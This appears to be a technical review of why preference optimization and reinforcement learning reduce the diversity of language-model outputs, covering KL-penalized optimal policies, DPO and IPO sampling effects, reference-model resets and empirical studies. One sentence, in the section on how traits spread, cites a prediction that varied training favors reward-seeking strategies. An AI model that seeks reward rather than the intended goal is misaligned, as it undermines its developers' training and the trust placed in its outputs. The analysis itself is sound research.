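Many evolutionary algorithms replace candidates outright, so a variant can become extinct. A gradient step only changes probabilities, and a language model that samples from its full distribution gives every response a nonzero probability. In practice this difference may matter little, because a response with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly not appear in a training batch.

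A language model may still learn something about an answer it never samples from related answers that it does sample. In an evolutionary algorithm, new variants come from mutation and crossover, which usually make changes without regard to whether they are useful. A language model generalizes from its training, so raising the probability of one proof can also make other proofs that use the same idea more likely, including some that the model has never written. A lost variant can therefore return much more easily than under random mutation, where several changes may have to occur at once. Generalization can also remove variety quickly, since lowering the probability of one unusual response can lower the probability of others that resemble it.

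The table model treats each prompt as a separate population, but a language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a style that receives a high reward on one prompt can spread to others where nobody compared it with the alternatives. Tracking traits, such as a method of proof or a way of organizing a reply, may therefore be more useful than tracking individual responses.

The replicator equation can be adapted to groups of responses that share a trait. For GRPO, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar show that the logarithm of the ratio between two groups' probabilities changes in proportion to the difference in their success rates. Suppose a policy uses two methods equally often, one correct 90% of the time and the other 80%. If the policy is a table with a separate probability for each response, training removes the wrong versions of both methods, and they settle at about 53% and 47%.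 If the second method instead has a higher risk of errors that training cannot remove, the first method keeps gaining. So a method that gives good answers can disappear because it is less reliable.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, training in more varied environments favors strategies that work in many of them, such as seeking reward. The same reasoning might apply to a habit like ending every reply with a question. If raters slightly prefer the habit on most prompts, training would reinforce it on all of those prompts, while an approach that suits only one prompt would be reinforced only there. Varied training prompts would then not guarantee varied responses.

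The reference model has no counterpart in a basic evolutionary algorithm. It resembles a permanent copy of the first generation that keeps pulling the population back. With a KL penalty, the replicator equation for two answers becomes

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_a}{p_b}=f_a-f_b-\beta\left(\log\frac{p_a}{p_b}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\right)$$

If the answers are equally good, the penalty pulls their ratio back to its value in the reference model, which counteracts drift. In the noise model with a batch of 8, a learning rate of 0.1 and $\beta=0.1$, two answers that start at 50% typically stay between about 37% and 63%. For REINFORCE, Dang and colleagues prove that if training with the penalty converges, the good answers have the same ratios as in the starting policy. The penalty can therefore preserve variety among good answers but cannot add any.

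This protection requires a fixed reference model, because updating the reference lets chance losses accumulate. It also requires a large enough $\beta$, because when $\beta$ is very small, the pull toward the reference is too weak to keep both answers in the distribution despite the noise.

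## What the training objective favours even when it is solved exactly

The KL-penalized objective has a single best policy, and the formula for it does not depend on how a developer trains toward it. If that policy lacks diversity, a perfectly trained model would lack it too, whether or not training emphasizes the model's own outputs.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For one prompt, both parts of the objective are averages over the policy's responses, so they combine into one:

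$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The last denominator is not a probability distribution, because its values do not add up to one. Dividing by their sum $Z$ turns it into one:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}$$

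The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big]$$

$Z$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimal policy.

This formula describes one round of proportionate selection. The reference model is the inherited population, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the fitness, and $Z$ is the average fitness. There is no mutation, so a response that the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero. A smaller $\beta$ makes selection stronger. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the best response has 2.7 times the fitness of the worst at $\beta=1$ and about 22,000 times at $\beta=0.1$. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ means little without the scale of the rewards.

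### Equal rewards and unequal ones

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this solution to ask how much diversity the objective allows. $Z$ cancels when one compares two answers, which leaves

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}+\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}$$

If two answers have equal rewards, the last term is zero and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model at any $\beta$. This is usually the case for correct answers in mathematics training, where every correct answer gets a reward of 1 and every wrong one gets 0. With a small $\beta$, the best policy is then almost exactly the reference model with its wrong answers filtered out. For example, if the reference model gives 36% probability to one correct answer, 4% to another and 60%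 to wrong ones, the best policy gives the two correct answers about 90% and 10%.

GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of diversity because they call a policy diverse only if all its high-reward answers are likely. But training has not changed the relative probabilities of the correct answers. The policy is narrow because the reference model was already narrow, as a result of earlier training and its data.

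If instead the reference model gives two answers the same probability, only the reward gap matters. At $\beta=0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer $e^{100}$, or about $2.7\times10^{43}$, times as likely as the other. A gap this small may be just an error in the reward model, but it has the same effect as a real difference in quality.

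*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same best policy but concludes nearly the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents collapse because every answer keeps a nonzero probability. Every answer does keep a nonzero probability, but in practice nobody will ever sample one with a probability of one in $10^{43}$. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a better description, in which maximizing the average reward creates the pressure to collapse and the KL penalty only opposes it.

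When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, $\beta$ decides which answer wins. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, a familiar answer has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model. A less familiar one has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two are equally likely when

$$\beta=\frac{1-0.75}{-4.05+5.95}\approx0.132$$

The optimal policy favors the familiar answer when $\beta$ is above this value and the better answer when $\beta$ is below it. The better answer is 0.8 times as likely as the familiar one at $\beta=0.15$, 1.8 times as likely at 0.10, and about ten billion times as likely at 0.01. Their probabilities are within a factor of two of each other only when $\beta$ is between about 0.10 and 0.21. A developer would have to choose a $\beta$ in that range without knowing where it lies, and the range differs between pairs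 of answers.

### Reverse and forward KL

KL divergence is not symmetric. The standard penalty, reverse KL, averages over the policy's responses, and forward KL, $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi]$, averages over the reference model's. Researchers often say that reverse KL concentrates the policy on one peak while forward KL makes it cover all of them, and some have switched to forward KL to preserve diversity.

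That belief comes from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. A single bell curve cannot match two separate peaks, so it settles on one peak under reverse KL and spreads across both under forward KL. A distribution flexible enough to have two peaks can match the target exactly under either. What matters for a flexible policy is the target itself, and with a forward penalty GX-Chen and colleagues find that it is

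$$\pi_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. (The formula assumes that the reference model sometimes gives a top-scoring answer.) Answers with equal rewards again keep their ratio from the reference model. For unequal rewards, take two answers that the reference model gives half the time each, with rewards of 1 and 0.9:

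| $\beta$ | Ratio with reverse KL | Ratio with forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 0.001 | $2.7\times10^{43}$ to 1 | 200 to 1 |

At $\beta=0.1$ the choice of penalty hardly matters. At $\beta=0.001$ the better answer has more than 99% of the probability under either penalty, so a user would see little variety. But the forward penalty leaves the other answer at about 0.5%, which is enough for it to appear in later sampling and regain probability.

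### Where the responses come from

The best policy $\pi^*$ does not depend on who wrote the training responses. DPO has the same best policy as RLHF if the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the data cover every pair and the policy is flexible enough. Training on a dataset written entirely by other models could therefore lead to the ratio of $10^{43}$. A later abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* attributes the collapse to the objective "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used".

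Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that DPO's solution is the same for every sampling distribution only if preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, which they often do not when people disagree.

For some other objectives, sampling changes the solution even when preferences do fit. Identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO, scores a response by its average chance of beating the responses sampled for comparison. Suppose three answers A, B and C have Bradley–Terry scores of 1, 0 and −3, with a uniform reference model and $\beta=0.1$. If the sampler draws all three equally often, the best policy makes A about 5 times as likely as B. If it draws them 60%, 35% and 5% of the time, as a partly trained policy might, A becomes about 9 times as likely as B. This happens because A and B both nearly always beat C, so comparisons with C hardly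 distinguish them, and on-policy sampling replaces most of these with comparisons against A and B, which distinguish them better. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this effect for preferences with a consistent ranking, so emphasizing on-policy samples can make even IPO's exact solution less diverse.

### When weights leave the solution unchanged

On-policy weighting might also be expected to change where training ends up. *Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that in an idealized setting it does not. The method trains on pairs and takes the policy's own preference for $a$ over $b$ to be

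$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a)^{\alpha}}{\pi_\theta(a)^{\alpha}+\pi_\theta(b)^{\alpha}}$$

Training moves this number toward the rate at which people prefer $a$. The only resting point is a policy proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, and multiplying each pair's loss by a weight that depends on the current policy leaves that resting point unchanged. The theorem needs all of the following:

- The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.
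- The dataset is so large that the observed preference rates are exact, and every possible pair of responses has some chance of appearing in it.
- The policy is a table with a separate probability for every response to every prompt.
- Each weight is positive and is the same whichever response won.
- The gradient calculation treats the weights as constants.
- Training follows the gradient in continuous time, and the loss has no KL term.

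Each pair contributes to the policy's update in proportion to its weight times the gap between the real preference rate and the policy's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one policy matches the real rate on every pair, so every gap is zero and the update is zero whatever the weights are. Training cannot settle at any other policy, because with the weights frozen at their current values, the loss has a single minimum, and it is always this same policy.

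The same reasoning applies to the DPO loss, which builds the reference model into the policy's implied preferences. WPO's weight meets the theorem's conditions, so with a tabular policy and unlimited data, WPO and DPO both converge to $\pi^*$. WPO's preferred-side factor weights common answers more heavily early in training, but in this setting their advantage is temporary.

The symmetry condition rules out weighting by only one of the two responses, as the WPO ablations did. Take two equally good one-token answers with reference probabilities of 80% and 20%, and $\beta=0.1$. If each pair's weight is the probability of its dispreferred response, the two pushes balance when the ratio $R$ between the answers satisfies

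$$\left(\frac{R}{4}\right)^{0.1}=\frac{1}{R}$$

which gives $R\approx1.13$, or a split of 53% to 47%. If the weight is the probability of the preferred response, the common answer keeps gaining until it has nearly everything. Length normalization weakens both effects for long responses, but this is another reason to prefer the dispreferred-side weight.

### Finite data and limited capacity

Real datasets are finite, and many label each pair only once. On a single labeled pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, so no finite ratio between their probabilities minimizes it. The result then depends on the weights, the learning rate and when training stops.

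More labels help, but chance still produces results that no set of scores can fit. For example, suppose three equally good answers get four labels per pair, and A happens to beat B three times out of four while the other two comparisons are tied. The ties imply that all three answers are equal, which the A–B result contradicts. At $\beta=0.1$, the DPO loss is lowest when the ratio of A's probability to B's is about 950 times what it was in the reference model. If the A–B pair counts four times as much as each of the others, because both answers are already common, this rises to about 13,000. Most of the shift comes from treating four noisy labels as exact, but the weighting increases it.

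Limited capacity has a similar effect. A neural network cannot set the ratio for every pair of responses independently, so it has to fit some pairs badly. On-policy weights shift the errors toward pairs with unlikely responses, and those responses could include many unusual answers that some people prefer. The distinction between reverse and forward KL may matter again here, since it applies when a distribution cannot match its target.

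*Soft Preference Optimization* tests a weight that favors pairs whose responses are likely under the current policy. Llama 2 7B trained with this weight had a win rate of 61.6% against the starting model, compared with 60.8% without it. After adjustment for length, the win rates were 56.3% and 53.2%. So policy-dependent weights can affect a real model, but the difference might come only from faster progress in training, and the experiment did not measure diversity.

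### Stopping before the optimum

A policy can also lose good answers on its way to an optimum that favors them. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case with one prompt in which the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six, so twenty samples would include it at least 97% of the time. The policy is a table of logits trained using REINFORCE with exact gradients, so the result isn't due to chance. The average reward rises throughout training, yet the best answer first becomes exponentially rare. Recovery then takes exponentially many steps because the policy gives the best answer too rarely for training to reinforce it much.

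The cause is the extra factor $p_i$ in the ordinary policy gradient. If three answers have probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20% and rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, the average reward is 0.74. The best answer's logit rises at a rate of $0.2\times0.26=0.052$, while the second-best answer's rises at $0.6\times0.16=0.096$. The second-best answer therefore extends its lead at first, and the best one starts to catch up only after the worthless answer has lost most of its probability. The setback is mild here but extreme in Huang and colleagues' construction.

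A KL penalty toward the starting model does not prevent this. The penalty has to be weak to let the policy get close to the highest reward, and a weak penalty strongly counteracts the decline of the best answer only after that answer has become extremely rare. A developer who stops training while the reward is on a plateau would therefore get a policy that has almost lost the answer $\pi^*$ favors most. In this case on-policy emphasis does add to the loss of diversity, but only when averaging over the policy's own responses is combined with ordinary gradient steps on the logits.

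### Resetting the reference model

To remedy this, Huang and colleagues use a strong penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the latest policy. They prove that if training solves each round accurately enough, then on most prompts the policy's chance of giving a best answer never falls below half the starting model's.

According to *TPMM-DPO* (2026), iterative DPO typically resets the reference model to the previous round's final policy, which carries any errors forward. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes several methods that do this and reports one comparison in which an updated reference model worked better than a fixed one.

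But resets also undo the limit that the penalty places on concentration. If the reward stays the same and training solves each round exactly, every round multiplies the last policy by the same factor:

$$\pi_1\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta},\qquad \pi_2\propto\pi_1\,e^{r/\beta}\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{2r/\beta},\qquad\ldots,\qquad \pi_k\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{kr/\beta}$$

So $k$ rounds at $\beta$ have the same result as one round at $\beta/k$. With $\beta=0.1$ and two answers whose rewards differ by 0.1, each round multiplies the ratio of the better answer's probability to the other's by $e$. If the two start out equally likely, the better answer has 73% of their combined probability after one round, 88% after two and 99.3% after five. The ratio after five rounds is $e^5$, or about 148 to 1.

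Equally rewarded answers keep their ratio however many exact rounds there are, though in real training resets also let drift build up.

A partial reset limits the compounding. Chen and colleagues study a reference model that averages the log-probabilities of the latest policy and the original model. If the latest policy has a weight of $m$ in this average and the reward is fixed, the reward's contribution to the log-ratio settles at

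$$\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta\,(1-m)}$$

In the same example with $m=0.8$, the ratio again levels off near 148 to 1. With $m=1$, a full reset, it rises without limit. Chen and colleagues prove that, for IPO and preferences with a strict, consistent ranking, full resets eventually put all the probability on the top answer. Their update rule has the same result if every comparison comes from a fixed outside source, because the top answer still gains probability in each round. Resets can therefore cause collapse without any on-policy data.

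They also simulated these updates on 4,924 small preference tables built from ratings of real model responses, and the policies became nearly deterministic as resets became fuller or updates more aggressive. However, they report only the product of the on-policy share of the data and the update size, so the simulations cannot show how much the on-policy share contributed.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) offers some evidence from language models too. Repeated rounds of DPO amplified personality traits in Qwen3-4B-Instruct when each round began from the previous round's model and used it as the reference, but not when each round began from the initial model and used that as the reference. This fits the compounding formula, but the experiment changed the starting weights and the reference model together, and a stronger trait is not the same as lower diversity.

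### Dividing the loss between the objective and on-policy emphasis

The log-ratio formula gives a baseline for real training runs. The objective explains a change in the ratio between two answers by a factor of up to $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is their reward gap, or up to $e^{k\Delta r/\beta}$ after $k$ resets. It does not explain any change in the ratio between answers with equal rewards, or a best answer becoming rarer. On-policy emphasis can cause both through drift, by giving common answers extra gains, or by determining which errors a limited model makes.

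In an experiment that allows such a comparison, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. With an ordinary KL penalty, every run but one collapsed to a single number. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the starting model already favored. Many runs with MARA, the researchers' method for equalizing good answers, kept both numbers.

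This result doesn't support their theory, because the formula predicts something else. The rewards were equal, so an exact solution would have kept the starting model's ratio of correctly formatted 1s to 2s. Collapse onto 1 is consistent with an exact solution only if the starting model almost never wrote 2, and the runs that settled on 2 reversed the ratio, which no value of $\beta$ can do. Something in the training process must have caused this loss of diversity, most likely the model's learning from its own samples.

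## Measured diversity under on-policy and off-policy training

A direct test of on-policy emphasis would involve training two copies of a model with the same loss, one on a fixed set of responses and the other on responses it keeps regenerating, and then comparing how varied their answers are. Two studies from Meta come close. Most other measurements compare training methods or stages that differ in several ways.

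### Offline and online DPO on one prompt

Lanchantin and colleagues also used the prompt that produced so many people called Astrid as a training task. They gave an answer a reward of 1 if it was valid, meaning it had all three attributes in the requested format and nothing else, and 0 otherwise. For ordinary DPO, they paired a valid answer, as the preferred response, with an invalid one. They ran DPO offline, on the starting model's own answers, and online. They also fine-tuned the model directly on valid answers, both offline and online.

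They then sampled 10,000 answers from each model at temperature 1. The diversity columns give the number of different values as a percentage of the valid answers.

| Model | First names | Cities | Occupations | Average | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.5% | 13.8% | 27.9% | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| Offline fine-tuning | 22.2% | 9.1% | 21.0% | 17.4% | 99.6% |
| Online fine-tuning | 24.9% | 6.9% | 19.5% | 17.1% | 99.5% |
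| Offline DPO | 23.0% | 10.4% | 27.9% | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| Online DPO | 11.6% | 3.2% | 10.8% | 8.5% | 99.99% |

Online DPO produced less than half as much diversity as offline DPO. The training objective doesn't explain this difference. Every valid persona had the same reward, so the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective would have kept their relative probabilities the same as in the starting model.

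The starting model is harder to compare because it gave only 4,551 valid answers, against 9,925 for offline DPO, and the percentage of different values tends to fall in larger samples as more answers repeat earlier ones. The starting model produced about 1,390 different first names and offline DPO about 2,280, so the apparent loss under offline DPO may be only an effect of sample size. Online DPO did lose variety, producing about 1,160 different first names, fewer than the starting model, from more than twice as many valid answers.

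Offline and online DPO gave almost the same number of valid answers, so sample size does not affect the gap in diversity between them. But online DPO trained for longer. The experimenters checked each run every 50 updates and chose a checkpoint by its reward, picking update 50 for offline DPO and update 400 for online DPO. At 16 pairs per update, offline DPO had trained on 800 pairs and online DPO on 6,400. Longer training could account for some or all of the gap.

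The two fine-tuning runs are better matched, at 500 updates offline and 400 online, and refreshing the samples made almost no difference to their average diversity. This agrees with the theory, in which refitting a model to its own filtered samples leaves the ratios between valid answers alone. Fresh samples were not enough to narrow the model here. If they contributed to the loss under online DPO, they did so in combination with the DPO loss and the choice of pairs. (The same online setup made personas more varied when the experimenters chose rare personas as the preferred responses.)

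Large losses can also occur without fresh samples. In a second task, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. The starting model wrote 100 answers per title, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. Before training, sixteen answers to one title contained 47.8 different words on average. Offline DPO reduced this to 31.1, and fine-tuning on the best answers alone reduced it to 22.8. The two methods reached almost the same average reward. The objective itself could explain much of this loss, because some answers scored higher than others.

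### From stored to fresh responses

In their later study, Lanchantin and colleagues varied how often the generator received the latest weights. They trained separate copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on chat and on mathematics. The chat runs lasted up to 1,500 updates on 1,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The table gives, in percent, length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates under two automatic judges and accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems.

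| Training | Win rate, GPT-4 judge | Win rate, GPT-4o judge | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 32.0 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 53.7 |
| Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 81.6 | 61.1 | 57.2 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 58.1 |

The DPO runs on chat used the same β, learning rate and fixed reference model, so comparing them isolates the effect of fresh responses on performance fairly well. But one pass through the chat prompts takes 32 updates, so a full offline run would reuse each stored pair about 47 times, while an online run gets new pairs on every pass. Part of the online advantage could come from more distinct training data rather than from the data being on-policy.

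The study's only measure of diversity is the entropy of the next-token distribution, averaged over the tokens of the training responses. Entropy is high when many next tokens are plausible and zero when one is certain. On mathematics, it fell substantially in every kind of run, including semi-online runs, except offline DPO. It fell even where the average response length stayed the same.

The offline exception is weak evidence that stored responses preserve diversity, because the experimenters computed entropy in that run on stored responses rather than on text from the current model. A model can spread probability across many continuations of a stored response and still generate nearly the same answer each time it samples. Lanchantin and colleagues acknowledge that offline DPO may also have reduced entropy undetected.

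Entropy also fell less on chat than on mathematics, although chat win rates rose far more than mathematics accuracy. One suggested explanation is that the reward model gives graded scores, whereas a mathematics answer is simply right or wrong. Entropy does not show what kind of variety was lost. Since accuracy rose on mathematics, some of the lost entropy may have come from wrong answers. A model may also become surer of its wording while using the same range of methods.

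Online DPO collapsed in a different way when its reference model was fixed. Early in the mathematics training, short responses were more likely to be correct than long ones, and the model learned to write shorter and shorter responses while its reward on held-out problems fell. Updating the reference model along with the generator prevented this, but entropy still declined. The main online and semi-online DPO runs on mathematics therefore used a moving reference, while the offline run used a fixed one, which is a second difference between them. A moving reference cannot be the only cause of the entropy loss, because GRPO also lost entropy with a fixed reference, although its penalty was very weak ($\beta=0.001$).

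### Losses at each stage of training

Early measurements linked the loss of diversity to reinforcement learning. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF with PPO reduced diversity in summarization, both within and across prompts. They found no meaningful difference for instruction following, as Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. Later work has shown that much of the loss can occur before preference training begins.

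Karouzos and colleagues measured this on 15 tasks with 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, a family of open models with published training data. All the checkpoints have about 7 billion parameters and descend from one base model. The Think models reason in writing before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. Both go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO. The RL-Zero models skip the first two stages. The table gives the average change in mean embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's value.

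| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Only the reinforcement learning stage sampled from the current policy. The supervised examples came from other models, and the DPO stages used fixed datasets built largely from other models' responses. So the biggest losses came with off-policy data, and the on-policy stage barely changed the averages. If on-policy emphasis were the main cause of narrowing, one would expect nearly the opposite pattern.

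Instruct's supervised fine-tuning started from the Think model, which had already lost 62% of its diversity, so the −38% for Instruct is misleading as a measure of loss from that stage. The stage restored diversity, recovering 40% of what the Think model had lost on the median task. The Think data came from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while the Instruct data drew on more sources. DPO may have removed more diversity from Instruct simply because Instruct had more left.

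On-policy training also had some large effects that are not visible in the averages. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, reinforcement learning cut Instruct's embedding distance from 0.141 to 0.078, a loss equal to 37% of the base model's value. On Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions, three of the six RL-Zero models kept about 97% or more of the base model's diversity, and the other three kept only about half. All six trained on their own samples, but with different rewards or for different lengths of time.

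RL-Zero's 93% is hard to compare with the other figures because the RL-Zero models improved much less. On GSM8K, their first answers were correct 50% to 61% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. They kept nearly all of the base model's diversity in creative writing, but their training did not reward good stories, and a judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. Think and Instruct won more than 97% of such comparisons. Reinforcement learning with a reward for good stories might have removed far more variety.

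Sampling temperature probably matters less. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at 0.6, although the base model's developers recommend 1.0. Compared with the recommended settings, this reduced the base model's embedding distance by an average of 11%, far too little to explain a loss of 62%. But a low temperature makes a concentrated distribution look more concentrated. If a temperature of 0.6 applied to whole answers, a split of 80% to 20% would become about 91% to 9%.

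Making the Think models answer without written reasoning reduced accuracy on many tasks but did not restore diversity overall, so the loss of diversity comes from what the models learned in training rather than from the written reasoning itself.

Supervised fine-tuning can make a model's responses more varied. Skobelev and colleagues measured how often two independent responses to one prompt match, and divided this by the same rate in human data. A ratio above 1 means the model is less varied than people. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four models they tested had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After enough fine-tuning on real survey answers, the medians for all four came close to 1. For programming problems, they used a graded similarity between programs instead of exact matches, and the ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64. Some models were therefore more varied than human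 programmers before fine-tuning, which moved the medians toward 1 whether they started above or below it.

They also prove that the gap between the two matching rates is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the data's distribution to the model's. A model that fits its data closely enough must therefore be about as varied as the data. The Olmo 3 results are consistent with this, since a model that learns to imitate two similar teachers should have roughly their range of answers.

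### How much of the loss survives among correct answers

Part of the loss in diversity is only the removal of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues estimate that narrowing among correct answers accounts for 83% of the fall in embedding distance on formatting instructions, 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on MBPP (a set of short programming tasks), and less than 10% on HumanEval.

On GSM8K, the distance fell from 0.172 for the base model to 0.051 for the final Think model over all answers, and from 0.135 to 0.050 over correct ones. The fall among correct answers was about 70% of the fall over all answers, and the equivalent figure for MBPP was 65%. These shares are uncertain, partly because the distance among correct answers can be computed only for prompts with at least two of them, so the base model's score excludes many of the problems that were difficult for it. Still, a substantial part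 of the narrowing on mathematics happened among correct answers.

This kind of narrowing makes repeated sampling less useful. On algebra problems, Think, answering without written reasoning, and the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics both got about 49% right on the first attempt, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as diverse. Taking the most common of sixteen answers raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 percentage points, compared with 7 for Think.

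Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, calculated more exactly how much diversity a gain in accuracy has to remove. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on tic-tac-toe and three variants of it, where a solver can identify the best moves. Suppose a position has $n$ legal moves, of which $k$ are best, and the model plays a best move with probability $p$. Its entropy is greatest when it chooses evenly among the best moves and evenly among the rest:

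$$H_{\max}(p)=h_2(p)+p\log_2 k+(1-p)\log_2(n-k)$$

Here $h_2(p)$ is the entropy, in bits, of an event with probability $p$. With six legal moves and three best ones, the entropy ceiling is 2.05 bits at 90% accuracy and 1.58 bits at 100%. A model that always plays the same best move is also 100% accurate but has zero entropy, so it has lost 1.58 bits of diversity that it could have kept at the same accuracy.

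Sha and colleagues sampled eight moves in each of 200 positions per game, at several points during training. In most runs, entropy fell quickly during the first few passes through the data, before accuracy had risen much, and ended well below the ceiling. Some of the gap could come from the small sample size. A model that chose evenly among three moves would average about 1.38 bits in samples of eight, rather than 1.58. Small sample size cannot explain the near-zero entropies they found when they trained the model on one best move per position with written reasoning.

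The models' training data largely account for the result. Each position came with only one of its best moves, so a model that imitated the data perfectly would have zero entropy. When the data included all the best moves, the models that wrote out their reasoning stayed more varied at similar accuracy. The experiment shows that narrow data can remove good answers, but it does not test on-policy emphasis because it used no preference training and no samples from the model itself.

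### When the model also supplies the feedback

Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher's token probabilities. In on-policy self-distillation, the student generates the responses and the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) studies the case where that information is a correct solution sampled from the model. On a path-finding task and on science questions, self-distilled models matched or beat reinforcement learning in average performance, but their answers were much less diverse. Drawing more samples stopped improving their chance of success, and they failed on unfamiliar problems that needed a variety of strategies.

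The explanation rests on a score called pointwise conditional mutual information. For a response $y$ and a demonstration $c$ it is

$$\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x,c)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

which is positive if putting $c$ in the prompt makes $y$ more likely. The best policy under self-distillation raises the probability of responses with high scores. Because the demonstrations come from the model, common strategies appear in them more often, and a response that uses a common strategy will usually resemble the demonstration.

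In an invented example, a model uses two equally correct strategies, A and B, 80% and 20% of the time. When the demonstration uses A, the teacher gives A a probability of 95% and B 5%. When it uses B, the teacher gives A 20% and B 80%. Averaged over demonstrations, the teacher still uses A 80% of the time. But if the student minimizes its average reverse KL divergence from the teacher, its optimum depends on the average *logarithm* of the teacher's probabilities, and the ratio of A to B rises from 4:1 to about 8:1. This happens because the logarithm heavily penalizes the 5% probability that B receives after most demonstrations.

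Ideal reinforcement learning would keep the two strategies at a 4 to 1 ratio because they earn the same reward. Reinforcement learning and self-distillation both sample from the current policy, so on-policy sampling does not explain the difference between them. Self-distillation reduces response diversity because a strategy's frequency counts a second time through the feedback, as it did in some of the theoretical scoring rules.

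A later study, *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026), found a different pattern. On GSM8K, GRPO reduced diversity, while rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own correct answers, increased it. This difference in direction held across three random seeds. On-policy self-distillation changed diversity only slightly. On three measures, it lost about 5% to 30% as much diversity as GRPO with a length penalty, although each of those runs used a single seed. GRPO's first answers were about 6 percentage points more accurate than those of rejection fine-tuning, but the two methods showed no clear difference in the chance of solving a problem with 8 or 32 attempts. Diversity can therefore fall or rise when a model trains on its own outputs, even on the same problems.

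Whether the teacher sees privileged information may explain some of the disagreement about self-distillation. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* examines forks, the points in a response where several plausible continuations could lead to different lines of reasoning. Giving the teacher privileged information reduced the rate of forks in models that reason at length, but not in ordinary instruction-tuned models. In the reasoning models, it also reversed the gains that distillation brought without such information.

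### Does DPO make good answers equally common?

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar predicted that DPO would make all correct answers equally likely. The persona task is a good test of this because every valid persona earned the same reward, so under their prediction DPO should have made rare names more common. Instead, offline DPO still repeated a small set of names, and online DPO's outputs became far less varied.

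Other measurements don't support a general tendency toward equality either. Among correct GSM8K answers, DPO raised Instruct's embedding distance from 0.098 to 0.137, the direction the theory predicts. But the same training lowered it from 0.110 to 0.067 on algebra and from 0.140 to 0.082 on geometry. In Meta's mathematics runs, where all correct answers also had equal rewards, token entropy fell under online DPO.

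The mismatch arises partly because DPO in practice, unlike the version in the theory, can at most move the ratio between equally good answers back toward the reference model's ratio, which was very uneven for names.

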